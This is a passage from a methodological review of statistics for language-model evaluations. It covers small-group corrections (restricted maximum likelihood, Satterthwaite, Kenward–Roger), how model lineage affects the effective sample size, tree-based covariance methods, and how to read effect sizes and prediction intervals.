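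The intervals really were too narrow, for two reasons. Stegmueller had used ordinary maximum likelihood, which underestimates the variation between countries, and had taken critical values from the normal distribution. Elff and colleagues changed each of these separately, using 5,000 simulated data sets per condition. The middle column below gives the worst error rates they found, and the last column gives the theoretical rates for 12 groups and one group feature.

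| Method | Intervals that miss, worst case in the simulation | Predicted for 12 groups |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood, normal distribution | 23% | 10% |
| Restricted maximum likelihood, normal distribution | 14% | 8% |
| Maximum likelihood, t-distribution | 9% | 7% |
| Restricted maximum likelihood, t-distribution | about 5% | 5% |

The last method worked even with five countries. The disagreement with Bryan and Jenkins arises largely because they kept the normal distribution, although they already used restricted maximum likelihood for their linear regression. With 20 countries and one country feature, keeping the normal distribution is enough to produce an error rate of about 6.5%, close to what they found.

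Elff and colleagues also reanalysed a study of support for the European Union among 10,777 people in 14 countries. Stegmueller had found that the effects of trade balance and inflation were significant under ordinary maximum likelihood, but that their Bayesian intervals included zero. Elff and colleagues obtained almost the same intervals as the Bayesian method by using restricted maximum likelihood and a t-distribution with 9 degrees of freedom (14 countries − 4 country features − 1).

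Elff and colleagues' repair corrects the error rate but cannot make the estimate precise. In the 12-model example, the correct interval is still nearly 12 points wide. Their simulations also used simple data with well-behaved distributions, and they call for tests under more complicated conditions. Data from language models may well be more complicated, because one badly tuned model can lie far from all the others.

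### When slopes vary too

All of this becomes harder when the effect differs between groups. *Estimation of Random Coefficient Multilevel Models* (Bolin, Finch and Stenger, 2019) simulated small numbers of groups with varying slopes and compared four methods: a separate constant for each group, and mixed-effects regression fitted by restricted maximum likelihood, by restricted maximum likelihood with a small-sample correction, or by Bayesian estimation. Mixed-effects regression did better than separate constants when the slopes varied. Bayesian estimation could do better than restricted maximum likelihood, but only when its prior assumptions were correct.

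Family indicators give each family of language models its own constant. This removes differences in level between families, but the regression still fits one effect of size for all of them. If that effect varies between families, its standard error is too small for a claim about other families. *The Effects of Misspecifying the Random Part of Multilevel Models* found that holding a slope fixed when it varies between groups distorts standard errors more than letting it vary when it does not. The distortion was limited to the coefficient of the feature whose slope was misspecified, so researchers can check one feature at a time.

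### The Satterthwaite and Kenward–Roger corrections

The rule M − l − 1 works for nested data, such as people within countries. But in language model data, items and models are crossed, families differ in size and some models skip some items. There are then several variances to estimate, and the data contain different amounts of information about each.

The **Satterthwaite** correction works out the degrees of freedom from the uncertainty of the standard error:

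$$\nu = \frac{2\,(\widehat{SE}^{2})^{2}}{\text{Var}(\widehat{SE}^{2})}$$

If the squared standard error is very uncertain, the formula's denominator is large, so the degrees of freedom are few. In the 12-model example the formula gives 10, the same as the simple rule. In a regression with families, the result may be 6.3, for example, and it usually differs between coefficients.

The Kenward–Roger correction also adjusts the degrees of freedom, but first it enlarges the standard error, which the usual formula makes slightly too small by treating the estimated variances as if they were the true ones. *Harnessing Available Evidence in Single-Case Experimental Studies* reports that Ferron and colleagues compared five methods for small samples and found that only the Satterthwaite and Kenward–Roger corrections gave appropriate intervals. Both can be too strict. In *Type I error control for cluster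 randomized trials*, Nugent and Kleinman found that the Satterthwaite correction kept false positives at or below the stated rate but was sometimes too strict, while likelihood-ratio tests, a common alternative, could produce too many false positives.

Both corrections are easy to use for linear regressions. The R package lmerTest, for example, adds Satterthwaite degrees of freedom to the output of lme4. For logistic regressions, lme4 reports p-values from the normal distribution, so researchers who analyse right and wrong answers directly can easily miss the problem. Elff and colleagues found that the simple rule also worked for a close relative of logistic regression when they combined it with an approximate version of restricted maximum likelihood.

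Another solution is to compute one score per model and run an ordinary regression on those scores, as Trott and colleagues did. The number of observations then equals the number of models, so standard software uses the right t-distribution automatically. This works best when every model has answered the same items. Bryan and Jenkins recommend a similar two-step method for countries, partly because it lets researchers plot the countries and spot an outlier that drives the result.

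### Priors on the variation between groups

Bayesian methods average over the plausible values of an uncertain variance instead of picking one. They start from a **prior**, a probability distribution that describes how plausible each value is before seeing the data. For the standard deviation between models, a researcher might choose a prior that favours values below 10 points and makes values above 20 very unlikely. Because of the averaging, the regression doesn't treat the variation between models as exactly zero just because the sample happened to show little scatter.

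With few groups, the prior strongly influences the results. The scores of 12 models were compatible with a between-model standard deviation anywhere from 3.3 to 9.1 points. A prior that favours small values pulls the estimate towards the lower end and narrows the interval for size, and a very wide prior does the opposite. With six families, the data constrain the variation between families even less. Bryan and Jenkins therefore say it is essential to repeat the analysis with other priors. For language models, a reasonable starting point for the prior would be the variation that earlier studies found on similar benchmarks.

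Whether Bayesian estimation is worth the extra work depends on the study. *Evaluating the performance of Bayesian and restricted maximum likelihood estimation* compared it with the Kenward–Roger correction in simulated medical trials with few groups, and neither clearly did better. The Kenward–Roger intervals were sometimes slightly too wide. Bayesian estimation is more attractive for a complicated logistic regression, because the standard corrections are often unavailable.

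### Counting models or counting families

The relevant sample size may be the number of models or the number of families, depending on whether a feature varies within or between families and whether its effect is the same across them. The *INCLUDE-2.0* analysis of the language gap used 22 models from six families. The table applies the simple rule to a sample like this one.

| Coefficient | Degrees of freedom | Critical value |
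|---|---|---|
| Original language instead of English, if the gap differs between models | 22 − 1 = 21 | 2.08 |
| Size, if its effect is the same in every family (with family indicators) | 22 − 6 − 1 = 15 | 2.13 |
| Size, if its effect differs between families | 6 − 1 = 5 | 2.57 |
| A feature that is constant within each family, such as the tokenizer | 6 − 1 − 1 = 4 | 2.78 |

These are upper limits. Qwen and Gemma supply 14 of the 22 models, so the other families add little information about the effect of size. Adding ten more Qwen models would make the Qwen slope more precise but add no information about how slopes differ between developers. The rule also assumes that families are unrelated, which is often untrue because models can descend from another developer's base model.

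*The Influence of Sample Size on Parameter Estimates in Three-Level Random-Effects Models* notes that a group needs more members than it has random effects, so families with only two models also limit the analysis.

If there are only a few families, researchers also have to choose between a random intercept and family indicators. *Fixed or random* (Oberpriller, 2022) compared the two methods with two to eight groups. When only the intercepts varied between groups, the choice affected neither the false positive rate nor the chance of detecting a real effect. In that case, either method is acceptable for a feature like size, which varies within families. Family indicators can't be used to study a feature that is constant within families, because they absorb it completely.

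### Why there is no minimum number

Published minimums range from 5 groups to 100, partly because they serve different goals. Bryan and Jenkins cite a rule from Maas and Hox of 10 groups for unbiased average effects, 30 for good estimates of variances and 50 for accurate standard errors. In *Sufficient Sample Sizes for Multilevel Modeling*, Maas and Hox found biased standard errors at the group level with 50 groups or fewer. Meuleman and Billiet asked for 50 to 100 countries for a more complex kind of regression, and *How few countries will do?* reanalysed their simulation because Bayesian methods should work with far fewer. Elff and colleagues needed only five, but they only checked whether intervals for an average effect had the right error rate, and those intervals can be very wide.

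The size of the effect matters at least as much. Suppose the between-model standard deviation is again 5 points, the standard deviation of log size is 0.6 and each model answers 1,000 items. For an 80% chance of a significant result, a study needs about 10 models if the true effect is 10 points per tenfold increase in size, 27 if it is 5 points and 150 if it is 2 points. It would need fewer models if their sizes varied more, and more if the regression included a second feature correlated with size.

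### How the warnings have reached language model research

Some researchers who test language models now cite this literature. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) tested the cultural values of 20 models with 225 short scenarios, each offering two defensible choices. Eleven of the models also answered in Russian. The paper warns that with panels of 11 to 20 models, tests with a stated false positive rate of 5% actually have a rate of 8 to 12%. It also gives a standard minimum of about 50 groups.

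Didenko and colleagues credit the minimum to the economists Cameron and Miller. It concerns cluster-robust standard errors, which allow for related answers by using each group's residuals instead of a random intercept. The paper gives no citation for the false-positive rate of 8 to 12%, but it is plausible. In a regression with one model feature, ordinary maximum likelihood with normal critical values should give a rate of about 11% with 11 models and 8% with 20. Restricted maximum likelihood and the t-distribution would bring both rates close to 5%, so the inflation comes from the method of analysis and is avoidable even in a small panel.

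Didenko and colleagues averaged each model's repeated answers to a scenario. Most models answered each scenario 30 times at temperature 0, a setting that makes a model give nearly the same answer every time. Counting every run separately would turn 225 observations per model into 6,750. Because the intraclass correlation within a scenario is close to 1, the design effect is close to 30, and the standard errors would be too small by a factor of about √30, or 5.5.

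GYROval reasonably does not treat its 20 models as a random sample, because it tests whether these particular models keep the same ranking when the topic, role, language or temperature changes. The main source of uncertainty is therefore the scenarios. De Marez and colleagues also separated uncertainty due to the questions from uncertainty due to the models, by redrawing questions and pairs of models separately. If someone used the GYROval data to ask whether Russian-developed models hold different values from others, the models would become the sample. Judging by their names alone, there are five pairs of close relatives, such as GigaChat-2-Max and GigaChat-2-Pro, so that comparison would rest on at most 15 families.

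## How does shared lineage change the analysis?

Models from the same family tend to fall on the same side of the regression line, so each extra family member adds less evidence than an unrelated model would. But the family name is only a rough guide to lineage, because some closely related models have different names and even different developers.

### How models become related

| Relation | What passes on | Example |
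|---|---|---|
| Common base model | all the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) | Llemma, a mathematics model built on Llama 2 |
| Pruning | part of the weights | Llama 3.2 3B, cut down from Llama 3.1 8B |
| Common data | no weights, but the same text to learn from | Pythia models of different sizes |
| Distillation | answers that one model writes and another learns from | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B |
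| Merging | an average of several models' weights | a blend of two tuned versions of Mistral 7B |

Grouping models by developer and generation puts Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.2 in separate families, although the smaller Llama 3.2 models were initialized from Llama 3.1 8B's weights. It also separates Llama 2 from Miqu 70B, a leaked Mistral model derived from Llama 2 70B.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) found both links in the models' weights. A model starts training from random weights, so the order of its internal units is arbitrary. Fine-tuning leaves each unit roughly where it was, but similar units in two models that started separately would share positions only by chance. The test matches the units of one model to the most similar units of the other, then checks whether their positions agree more often than chance would allow.

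Among the 210 pairs formed by 21 models with the Llama 2 architecture, the test identified all 69 related pairs. It detected Llemma's relation to Llama 2 even though Llemma had trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third as many as Llama 2 was trained on. A second version of the test compares models with different architectures and can trace single layers. It showed, for example, that StripedHyena 7B shares layers with Mistral 7B.

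These tests detect only common starting weights. Zhu and colleagues count two models as independent if they started from different random weights, even if both trained on the same data or one was distilled from the other. That definition suits disputes over who copied a model, but a regression also has to account for common data, which can raise or lower the scores of several models together. The tests require access to the weights, so outsiders can't apply them to closed models.

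### Comparing what models write

Other methods compare outputs instead. Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, borrowed a measure from population genetics and applied it to 111 open and 45 closed models. They gave each model 128 unfinished pieces of text, collected 32 continuations of each, and kept the first four characters. The similarity of two models is

$$S = \frac{\sum_g\sum_a P_1(a|g)\,P_2(a|g)}{\sqrt{\sum_g\sum_a P_1(a|g)^2\;\sum_g\sum_a P_2(a|g)^2}}$$

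where P(a|g) is the share of a model's continuations of text g that begin with the characters a. S is 1 if two models continue every text in the same proportions and 0 if their continuations never match. The negative logarithm of S serves as a distance, from which standard software builds a family tree. For five Mistral models whose history is public, the tree had the right branches.

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLM DNA*, object that four characters carry little information about whole sentences. They converted complete answers to 600 prompts into numerical summaries of meaning and built a tree of 305 models from 153 organisations, which revealed previously undocumented relationships. Families also changed at different speeds, which fits poorly with a regression that treats members as equally similar in every family.

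Models can produce similar outputs for reasons other than shared lineage. Two large models, for example, may give the same answers because both are correct. A regression that adjusts for output similarity could therefore remove part of the effect of model size that it is meant to estimate.

If relatedness matters for test scores, models that write alike should also make the same mistakes. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested this on 38 models from 20 providers (703 pairs). They collected 50 replies from each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts, then measured how well each pair's replies compress together, after controlling for reply length and character mix. They also ran the models on ten unrelated benchmarks and compared how often both models in a pair chose the same wrong answer with the rate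 expected by chance.

Pairs of models whose writing differed more shared fewer wrong answers. The average correlation was modest, at −0.22 with accuracy and similarity of meaning held constant, and it shrank to −0.11 when Tieman and Markou used a better measure of meaning. The 95% interval for the −0.22 average, −0.31 to −0.12, describes variation between the ten benchmarks, all run on the same 38 models. When the researchers resampled the models for each benchmark separately, the interval excluded zero on only four of the ten.

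A study of estimation questions seems at first to contradict the idea that model family matters. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) asked 15 open models for rough estimates of 529 quantities and measured each answer's error in powers of ten. For every pair of models, they correlated the average errors across questions.

| Pairs | Correlation of errors | Other pairs | p |
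|---|---|---|---|
| Same family, any generation | 0.833 | 0.825 | .36 |
| Same generation | 0.871 | 0.824 | .02 |

The first row shows no clear family effect, but it pools generations such as Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3. The second row is closer to the usual meaning of a family, and related models do resemble each other more there. Judging by the models' names, though, that row probably includes only six pairs, all of them Qwen models. Its p-value also treats the pairs as independent, although some models appear in several of them. The study is therefore weak evidence either way about family resemblance. It is better evidence that all these models share many of their errors, though a few questions with extremely large or small answers inflate the correlations. More robust versions of the overall correlation are between 0.6 and 0.7.

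Errors common to all models cancel out when models are compared, just as item difficulty does. A regression is affected by how much more alike relatives are than unrelated models. If unrelated pairs correlate at 0.824, the remaining 0.176 can still differ between them, and models of the same generation share 0.047 of that, or about a quarter.

### How many unrelated models is a family worth?

The effective number of models is the number of unrelated models that would give the same precision as the related ones in the sample. It depends on the sibling correlation, which in a mixed-effects regression is the family's share of the variance between models:

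$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_a^2}{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_u^2}$$

Suppose families differ with a standard deviation of 10 points and models within a family with one of 5 points. Then ρ is 100/125 = 0.8. The design effect applies here too, with models grouped in families instead of answers grouped in models, so k siblings are worth

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

unrelated models. For four siblings it gives 4/3.4, or about 1.2.

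| Sibling correlation | Four siblings count as | Twelve models in three families count as |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 12 |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 3.5 |

Testing more models from the same family hardly helps. If the correlation between them is 0.8, the family counts as at most 1/0.8 = 1.25 independent models, however many members it has.

These figures apply to an average over models, or to a feature that is the same throughout a family, such as the tokenizer. Shared lineage makes comparisons within a lineage more precise. In units of one model's variance, the difference between two unrelated models has a variance of 2. For a base model and its tuned version, with a correlation of 0.8, the variance is 2 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.4 because what they share cancels out, so one related pair is as informative about tuning as five unrelated pairs.

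That fivefold gain assumes that tuning has the same effect in every lineage, but De Marez and colleagues found that it made most models more robust to pressure and some less so. If the effect of tuning varies with a standard deviation of 10 points, the variance of one comparison rises from 50 to 150 squared points for related pairs and from 250 to 350 for unrelated ones. This reduces the advantage of related pairs from a factor of 5 to a factor of 2.3.

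The same calculation applies when researchers combine answers from several models. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs*, Hirsch, Raab and colleagues (2026) had five models from different families vote on whether each of 63,529 software packages involves cryptography. If the votes were independent, the number of yes votes per package would have a variance of 0.38. The actual variance was 1.17, which gives a design effect of 3.1 and implies a correlation of 0.52 between the models' votes. By this measure, the five models were equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones.

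This figure shouldn't go into a regression on model features. Most packages plainly do or don't involve cryptography, and models that recognise this will agree. Five perfect models would agree every time, so they would count as one model. A regression with item intercepts already allows for such differences between items. It needs the correlation between sibling models in how far their overall scores lie from the regression line, and it has to estimate this from the families in the sample.

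### Galton's problem

Anthropologists, biologists and linguists have dealt with related observations for much longer. In 1889 Francis Galton pointed out that societies with similar customs may have inherited them from the same ancestors or copied them from each other, so they may not be independent cases. *Challenges of sampling and how phylogenetic comparative methods help* (Macklin-Cordes and Round, 2022) recounts how researchers have responded to this issue, now called Galton's problem.

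Linguists mostly dealt with shared ancestry by changing their samples. One widely used sample had 50 languages, with no more than one from any language family or cultural area. Matthew Dryer instead divided the world into five large areas and counted a pattern as significant only if it appeared in all five. Balanced samples discard most of the data, and the languages in them still aren't fully independent, because some families may be related in undiscovered ways.

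The equivalent for language models would be to keep one model per family. In the *INCLUDE-2.0* analysis of the language gap, that would leave six of the 22 models and discard the comparisons between model sizes within a family, which are the most precise in the data.

Biologists at first used balanced samples too, but Macklin-Cordes and Round describe how they later adapted their statistics to suit the data instead. In 1985 Joseph Felsenstein showed that treating related species as independent exaggerates statistical significance, and proposed analysing the differences between close relatives. Sister species share their history until they split, so the difference between them reflects only what happened since. Comparing a base model with its tuned version follows the same logic. Later methods build the whole family tree into the regression.

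Jäger (2026), in *Computational Typology*, shows how much shared lineage can matter. Across 1,182 languages, those with more speakers tend to have more distinct speech sounds, with a correlation of 0.39 (interval 0.34 to 0.44). When Jäger added an intercept for each language family, the correlation was 0.58 between families but −0.07 between languages of the same family. Small populations and small sets of sounds happen to be concentrated in the same parts of the world, so the overall correlation probably reflects history and geography.

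The missing family term in the false-belief study by Trott and colleagues leaves room for the same kind of error.

### Subfamilies, resampling and leaving families out

A family intercept is the simplest remedy, but Jäger names two weaknesses. It treats all members of a family as equally close, although Spanish is much closer to Portuguese than to Greek. It also assumes that members resemble each other equally in every family, although some language families are under a thousand years old and others more than ten thousand. Both problems also occur with language models. Pythia includes pairs of near-identical models, while the Gemma group in *INCLUDE-2.0* spans more than one generation.

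Nested groups deal with the first weakness. In the notation of lme4, a researcher could write

(1 | developer) + (1 | developer:family) + (1 | developer:family:base)

so that two tuned versions of one base model share three terms, two sizes of Qwen 2.5 share two, and a Qwen 2.5 and a Qwen 3 model share one. Each term needs enough groups to estimate its variance. With six families, four of which have two members, the software can't reliably tell the levels apart. The notation also has no place for a model that one developer built on another's base.

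Another approach keeps a simple regression and estimates uncertainty with a bootstrap that resamples whole families. This requires no assumption about how similar models in the same family are, but it does require many families. With only six, a typical resample contains just four different families, and the resulting intervals tend to be too narrow.

Tieman and Markou used a bootstrap too, but they could not simply redraw their 703 pairs, because each model appears in 37 of them. They write the variance of an average over all pairs as

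$$\text{Var}(\bar{x}) = \frac{4\sigma_g^2}{M} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{M(M-1)/2}$$

where M is the number of models, σ_g² the variance of a model's own contribution to every pair it is in, and σ_e² the variance peculiar to single pairs. Models' own contributions made up 59% of the variation in their measure of writing. Putting that share into the formula, an average over the 703 pairs is about as precise as one over 32 unrelated pairs.

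Their bootstrap therefore redraws models and rebuilds the pairs each time. In simulations with no real association, it gave a false positive 3% of the time, within the intended 5%. But it redraws models one by one, which treats two models from the same provider as unrelated. The 38 models came from 20 providers, so redrawing whole providers would be a stricter test and might give wider intervals.

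Researchers can also leave out one family at a time. Yax and colleagues did this with about 100 open models and report that similarities between models predict benchmark scores. If the aim is to estimate a feature's effect, researchers can check how much its coefficient changes each time. In *INCLUDE-2.0*, the average size slope would fall from 0.33 to 0.28 without Gemma and rise to 0.38 without Apertus, so no single family creates the effect of size.

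This check accounts for shared lineage only where the researcher has labelled the families correctly. Leaving out Llama 3.2 is a weak test if Llama 3.1 stays in, because the smaller Llama 3.2 models began as pruned versions of a Llama 3.1 model. A better test leaves out every model that descends from the same base, whatever its name, and the weight tests can help find them.

### A covariance matrix from a family tree

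The tree-based method replaces the yes-or-no question of family membership with degrees of kinship. It uses **generalised least squares**, a form of regression that takes expected similarities into account:

$$\hat\beta = (X^{\top}V^{-1}X)^{-1}X^{\top}V^{-1}y$$

Here y is the list of model scores, and X is the table of model features, with a column of ones for the intercept. V is the covariance matrix. Each diagonal entry is the variance of one model's deviation from the regression line, and each other entry is the covariance between two models' deviations. The diagonal of (XᵀV⁻¹X)⁻¹ gives the variances of the estimated coefficients.

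In an ordinary regression, every cell of V off the diagonal is zero. A family intercept puts the same positive number in each cell where two models belong to one family. With a tree, the number depends on how closely the two are related. Jäger uses

$$V_{ij} = \frac{\sigma^2}{2\lambda}\,e^{-\lambda t_{ij}}$$

where t is the length of the path through the tree from one language to the other, σ sets the amount of random change, and λ sets how quickly inherited resemblance fades. If λ is 0.2, two relatives at a distance of 1 have a correlation of 0.82, at a distance of 3 they have one of 0.55, and at a distance of 10 they have one of 0.14. The regression estimates λ from the data. A very large λ makes all the correlations vanish and brings back the ordinary regression. For language models, the noise from a limited number of items would go on the diagonal as an extra term.

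If two of three models are tuned versions of the same base and have a correlation of 0.8, an ordinary average still gives each model a third of the weight. Generalised least squares uses V to give the two related models 26% each and the unrelated model 47%. Together, the related models count for slightly more than the unrelated one because they aren't identical.

Adding a tree can also recover evidence that family intercepts miss. Jäger studied whether languages that put grammatical markers before a word also tend to put prepositions before a noun. With family intercepts, the correlation within families was 0.50, but the interval of −0.67 to 0.98 was too wide to tell us much. Adding the tree gave a correlation of 0.35, with an interval of 0.07 to 0.62, and fitted the data much better.

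Neither of the two large trees of language models was used for this purpose in the work that introduced it. Yax and colleagues used the similarities between models as predictors of benchmark scores in a regression, rather than as a covariance. Wu and colleagues tested their tree mainly on identifying related models and choosing a suitable model for each question. Neither project shows how much a tree would change the coefficient for size or tuning.

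Anyone who tried this would first have to decide what the branch lengths represent. They could be the number of training tokens since two models split, but developers often don't publish those numbers. They could also be distances between the models' outputs, but adjusting for those could remove part of the effect under study. Linguists' trees are imperfect too. In Jäger's tree, 25 of the 84 established language families with at least four members did not form a single branch, and he kept the family intercepts as a safeguard. Repeating the regression with several plausible trees would show whether the choice of tree changes the result.

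Jäger also argues that for observational data both variables should be modelled as evolving along the tree, whereas generalised least squares treats the features as given. This is a minor concern for model size, because developers choose new sizes for each release, but a larger one for the data mix, which they often carry over from one generation to the next.

### Features with one origin, models with several parents

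If a feature arose only once, modelling the covariance between related models can't isolate its effect. Suppose one developer invents a training method and uses it in a whole family of models, which hundreds of people then fine-tune. All the descendants inherit the method along with that developer's data, tokenizer and other choices. A regression can't separate the effects of these on the scores, however many descendants it includes.

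The standard error reflects this if the regression includes a family term. If one of six families has the feature, and the standard deviation between families is the same 10 points, the standard error of the feature's effect is 10 × √(1 + 1/5), or about 11 points, even with unlimited models in every family. With only four degrees of freedom, the 95% interval extends 30 points to either side. If three of the six families had adopted the feature independently, it would extend 23 points, still far too wide for most purposes. Without a family term, each descendant would count as new evidence, and the estimated standard error would be much smaller.

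The findings on code-heavy training data are partly of this kind, because so much of the evidence comes from the CodeGen family. Liu and colleagues' own training runs are more informative here than any correction for lineage.

Some models have more than one parent, which a tree can't represent. DeepSeek produced R1-Distill-Qwen-14B by training a Qwen model on answers from its own model R1, so the weights come from Qwen and the style of reasoning from R1. Fortuna and Bertalanič list it as a family of its own, which hides both connections. Merged models have several parents by construction. Biologists face the same problem with bacteria that exchange genes, and linguists with languages that borrow from their neighbours. Jäger's analysis leaves out this contact between languages.

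A mixed-effects regression can account for a model's known parents without a tree by giving the model a share of each parent family's intercept. For an equal merge of two unrelated families, each share would be one half. With the standard deviations used above, the merged model's expected correlation with members of either parent family would be about 0.5, compared with 0.8 between two ordinary models in the same family.

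No one knows the right shares to assign to each parent in distillation, and developers may not disclose it. Tieman and Markou suspect that distillation is one reason the models in their sample differ so little. A researcher who knows of a possible second parent can vary its share from 0 to 1 and see whether the coefficient of interest changes. When a parent is undisclosed, the regression may treat related models as unrelated, so its standard errors may be too small even if every family label is correct.

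## How should the effect sizes be read?

A coefficient is less precise when the models are few or closely related. Even a precise coefficient is easy to misread, because its size depends on the units, the sample of models and the other variables in the regression.

### Units and logarithms

In their study of single messages, Hackenburg and colleagues found a gain of 1.26 percentage points for a 2.7-fold increase in model size, which is one unit of natural log. For an increase by another factor, the gain is 1.26 points times the natural log of that factor.

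| Increase in size | Multiply by | Points gained | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7-fold | 1 | 1.26 | 0.65 to 1.87 |
| Twofold | 0.693 | 0.87 | 0.45 to 1.30 |
| Tenfold | 2.303 | 2.90 | 1.50 to 4.31 |

All three rows describe the same result. On this scale, going from 1 to 2 billion parameters adds 0.87 points, while going from 100 to 101 billion adds about 0.01. The conversion assumes that the line stays straight. The line predicts a gain of 2.90 points from 300 billion to 3 trillion parameters, but the log-logistic curve, which fitted somewhat better, predicts a gain of less than 1.

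Effects of training compute have to be converted separately from effects of model size, because compute also depends on the number of training tokens. Llama 3 8B and Qwen 1.5 7B are almost the same size, but the Llama model used 4.3 times as much compute because it trained on nearly four times as many tokens. A regression on size would predict almost no difference between their scores. The conversation study by Hackenburg and colleagues found a slope of 1.59 points per tenfold increase in compute, which predicts a difference of 1.0 point.

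Percentages can also make an effect sound larger than it is. In the conversation study, the prompt that asked for facts and evidence made models 27% more persuasive than the basic prompt did, a rise from 8.34 to 10.60 points on a 100-point scale.

### Standardised coefficients

To compare features with different units, researchers often divide each one by its standard deviation in the sample, so that the coefficient gives the change per standard deviation. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* does this for school mathematics problems in 15 languages, with 20 problems from each of 100 templates in every language. It tests 35 open instruction-tuned models from nine families. Eleven of them ran with reasoning both on and off, which makes 46 model versions. The logistic regression has random intercepts for family, model, model version, language, template and each pairing of a model version with a language.

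| Feature | Coefficient (logits) | What one unit means |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 1.77 | 3.6 times as many parameters |
| Web pages in the language | 0.77 | 7.3 times as many pages |
| Reasoning | 0.67 | switched from off to on |
| Grammatical distance from English | −0.25 | one standard deviation |

The paper ranks the features by these numbers, but reasoning is on a different scale from the rest. Thirteen of the 46 versions had reasoning on, so its standard deviation is 0.45, and its standardised coefficient would be only 0.30.

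Model size has the largest standardised coefficient, 1.77, partly because the models range from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, with a standard deviation of 1.87 doublings. Each doubling is worth 1.77/1.87 = 0.95 logits. In a study of models between about 7 and 32 billion parameters, the standard deviation might be 0.9 doublings. The same effect per doubling would then give a standardised coefficient of 0.85, barely larger than the one for web pages. Effects per doubling are therefore easier to compare across studies.

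Researchers sometimes express the effect of one feature as an equivalent change in another. According to the paper's abstract, a 32-billion-parameter model in Marathi performs like a 10-billion-parameter model in English. That ratio of about three is an average from the regression, and some model families are far from it. Gemma 3 27B scored 86.7% in Marathi, about the same as Gemma 3 4B in English (87.1%). Qwen 2.5 72B scored 80.2% in Marathi, slightly below Qwen 2.5 3B in English (81.5%), which makes the ratio for Qwen about 24.

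*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* converts differences between developers into compute in the same way. Microsoft's models did as well as small developers' models trained with 60.5 times as much compute. At the paper's rate of 0.79 logits per tenfold increase in compute, that advantage is 1.4 logits, enough to raise a score from 50% to 80%. The multiple is very sensitive to this rate. If a tenfold increase in compute added 0.6 logits instead of 0.79, the same advantage would equal more than 200 times the compute.

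### The average effect and the variation around it

An average effect is easier to judge when compared with the differences that the feature does not explain. In the message study, the scores of models of the same size had a standard deviation of 0.98 points, so the difference between two such models has a standard deviation of 0.98 × √2, or about 1.4 points. Doubling a model's size adds 0.87 points on average, so a model twice as large as another will be more persuasive about 74% of the time. With a tenfold difference in size, this rises to 98%.

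These percentages are rough. The 74% would fall to 64% if the variation between models were at the upper end of its interval (1.77 points). Single messages vary much more than model averages. If two models that differ tenfold in size each write one message on the same issue, the larger model's message will be more persuasive about 72% of the time.

The effect of size also differs between issues, with a standard deviation of 0.87 points per log unit. If the slopes follow a normal distribution, 95% of them lie between −0.45 and 2.97 (1.26 ± 1.96 × 0.87), and larger models would be less persuasive on about 7% of issues.

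In *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, the standard deviation between families is 1.31 logits after adjusting for size and reasoning. The difference between two families therefore has a standard deviation of 1.85 logits, about the same as the effect of doubling model size twice. The paper also reports family differences at three stages of the solution, using regressions that omit the reasoning feature.

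| Outcome | Standard deviation between families | Size coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Response contains the numbers the calculation needs | 0.001 | 0.49 |
| Response contains the correct intermediate results | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| Final answer is correct | 1.33 | 1.88 |

Families seem to differ little in picking out the right numbers but a lot in reaching the right answer, so the family variance for one outcome is a poor guide to the variance for another, even on the same questions. With only nine families, though, the near-zero variance estimate for picking out the right numbers may be due to chance.

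### Prediction intervals

A confidence interval for an average effect becomes narrower as the study adds models and issues. It does not show how much the effect varies. *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis* describes this as a common misconception and recommends looking at the whole distribution of effects. A **prediction interval** does so. Guddat, Grouven and colleagues (2012), in *A note on the graphical presentation of prediction intervals in random-effects meta-analyses*, describe it as the region expected to contain about 95% of the true effects. A simple version is

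$$\hat\beta \pm 1.96\sqrt{SE^2+\tau^2}$$

where SE is the standard error of the average effect and τ is the standard deviation of the true effects. With more data SE approaches zero, but τ does not.

For the slope of persuasion on log model size, the standard error is 0.31 and the standard deviation of the slope across issues (τ) is 0.87. The confidence interval for the average slope is 0.65 to 1.87, and the prediction interval for a new issue is −0.55 to 3.07. So we can be confident that larger models are more persuasive on average, but much less confident that they will be more persuasive on a new issue. In their preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues plot a prediction interval across issues around the average line.

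The same method gives several intervals for how persuasive a model of average size is, depending on the claim.

| Claim about | 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|
| the average over models and issues | 4.1 to 7.5 |
| a new model, averaged over issues | 3.2 to 8.3 |
| a new model on a new issue | 0.5 to 11.0 |
| one message by a new model on a new issue | −2.7 to 14.3 |

With only ten issues, the standard deviations are themselves uncertain, so all but the first interval should be somewhat wider. *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* advises caution even when such intervals have about the right coverage on average, because a single interval can contain far more or far less than 95% of the true effects.

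The accuracy of a prediction also depends on whether the regression includes data from the model in question. The regression in *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* predicts a model's score in an untested language to within 6 percentage points on average, but it uses that model's scores in the other 14 languages. For a new model from a new family, the family and model terms are unknown, and together they have a standard deviation of 1.5 logits. If the regression predicts 50% for such a model on a typical question, the 95% interval runs from about 5% to 95%.

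### Logits and ceilings

One can convert a logistic coefficient into percentage points by turning the starting score into a logit, adding the coefficient and turning the result back into a percentage. Doubling model size adds 0.95 logits here.

| Starting score | Score after doubling | Gain in points | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (logit 0) | 72% (logit 0.95) | 22 | 44% |
| 90% (logit 2.20) | 96% (logit 3.15) | 6 | 59% |

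A model that starts at 50% gains more percentage points than one that starts at 90%, but eliminates a smaller share of its errors. These figures apply to one question of typical difficulty. Across all the templates, which range from easy to hard, a model that starts at 50% would rise to about 68%.

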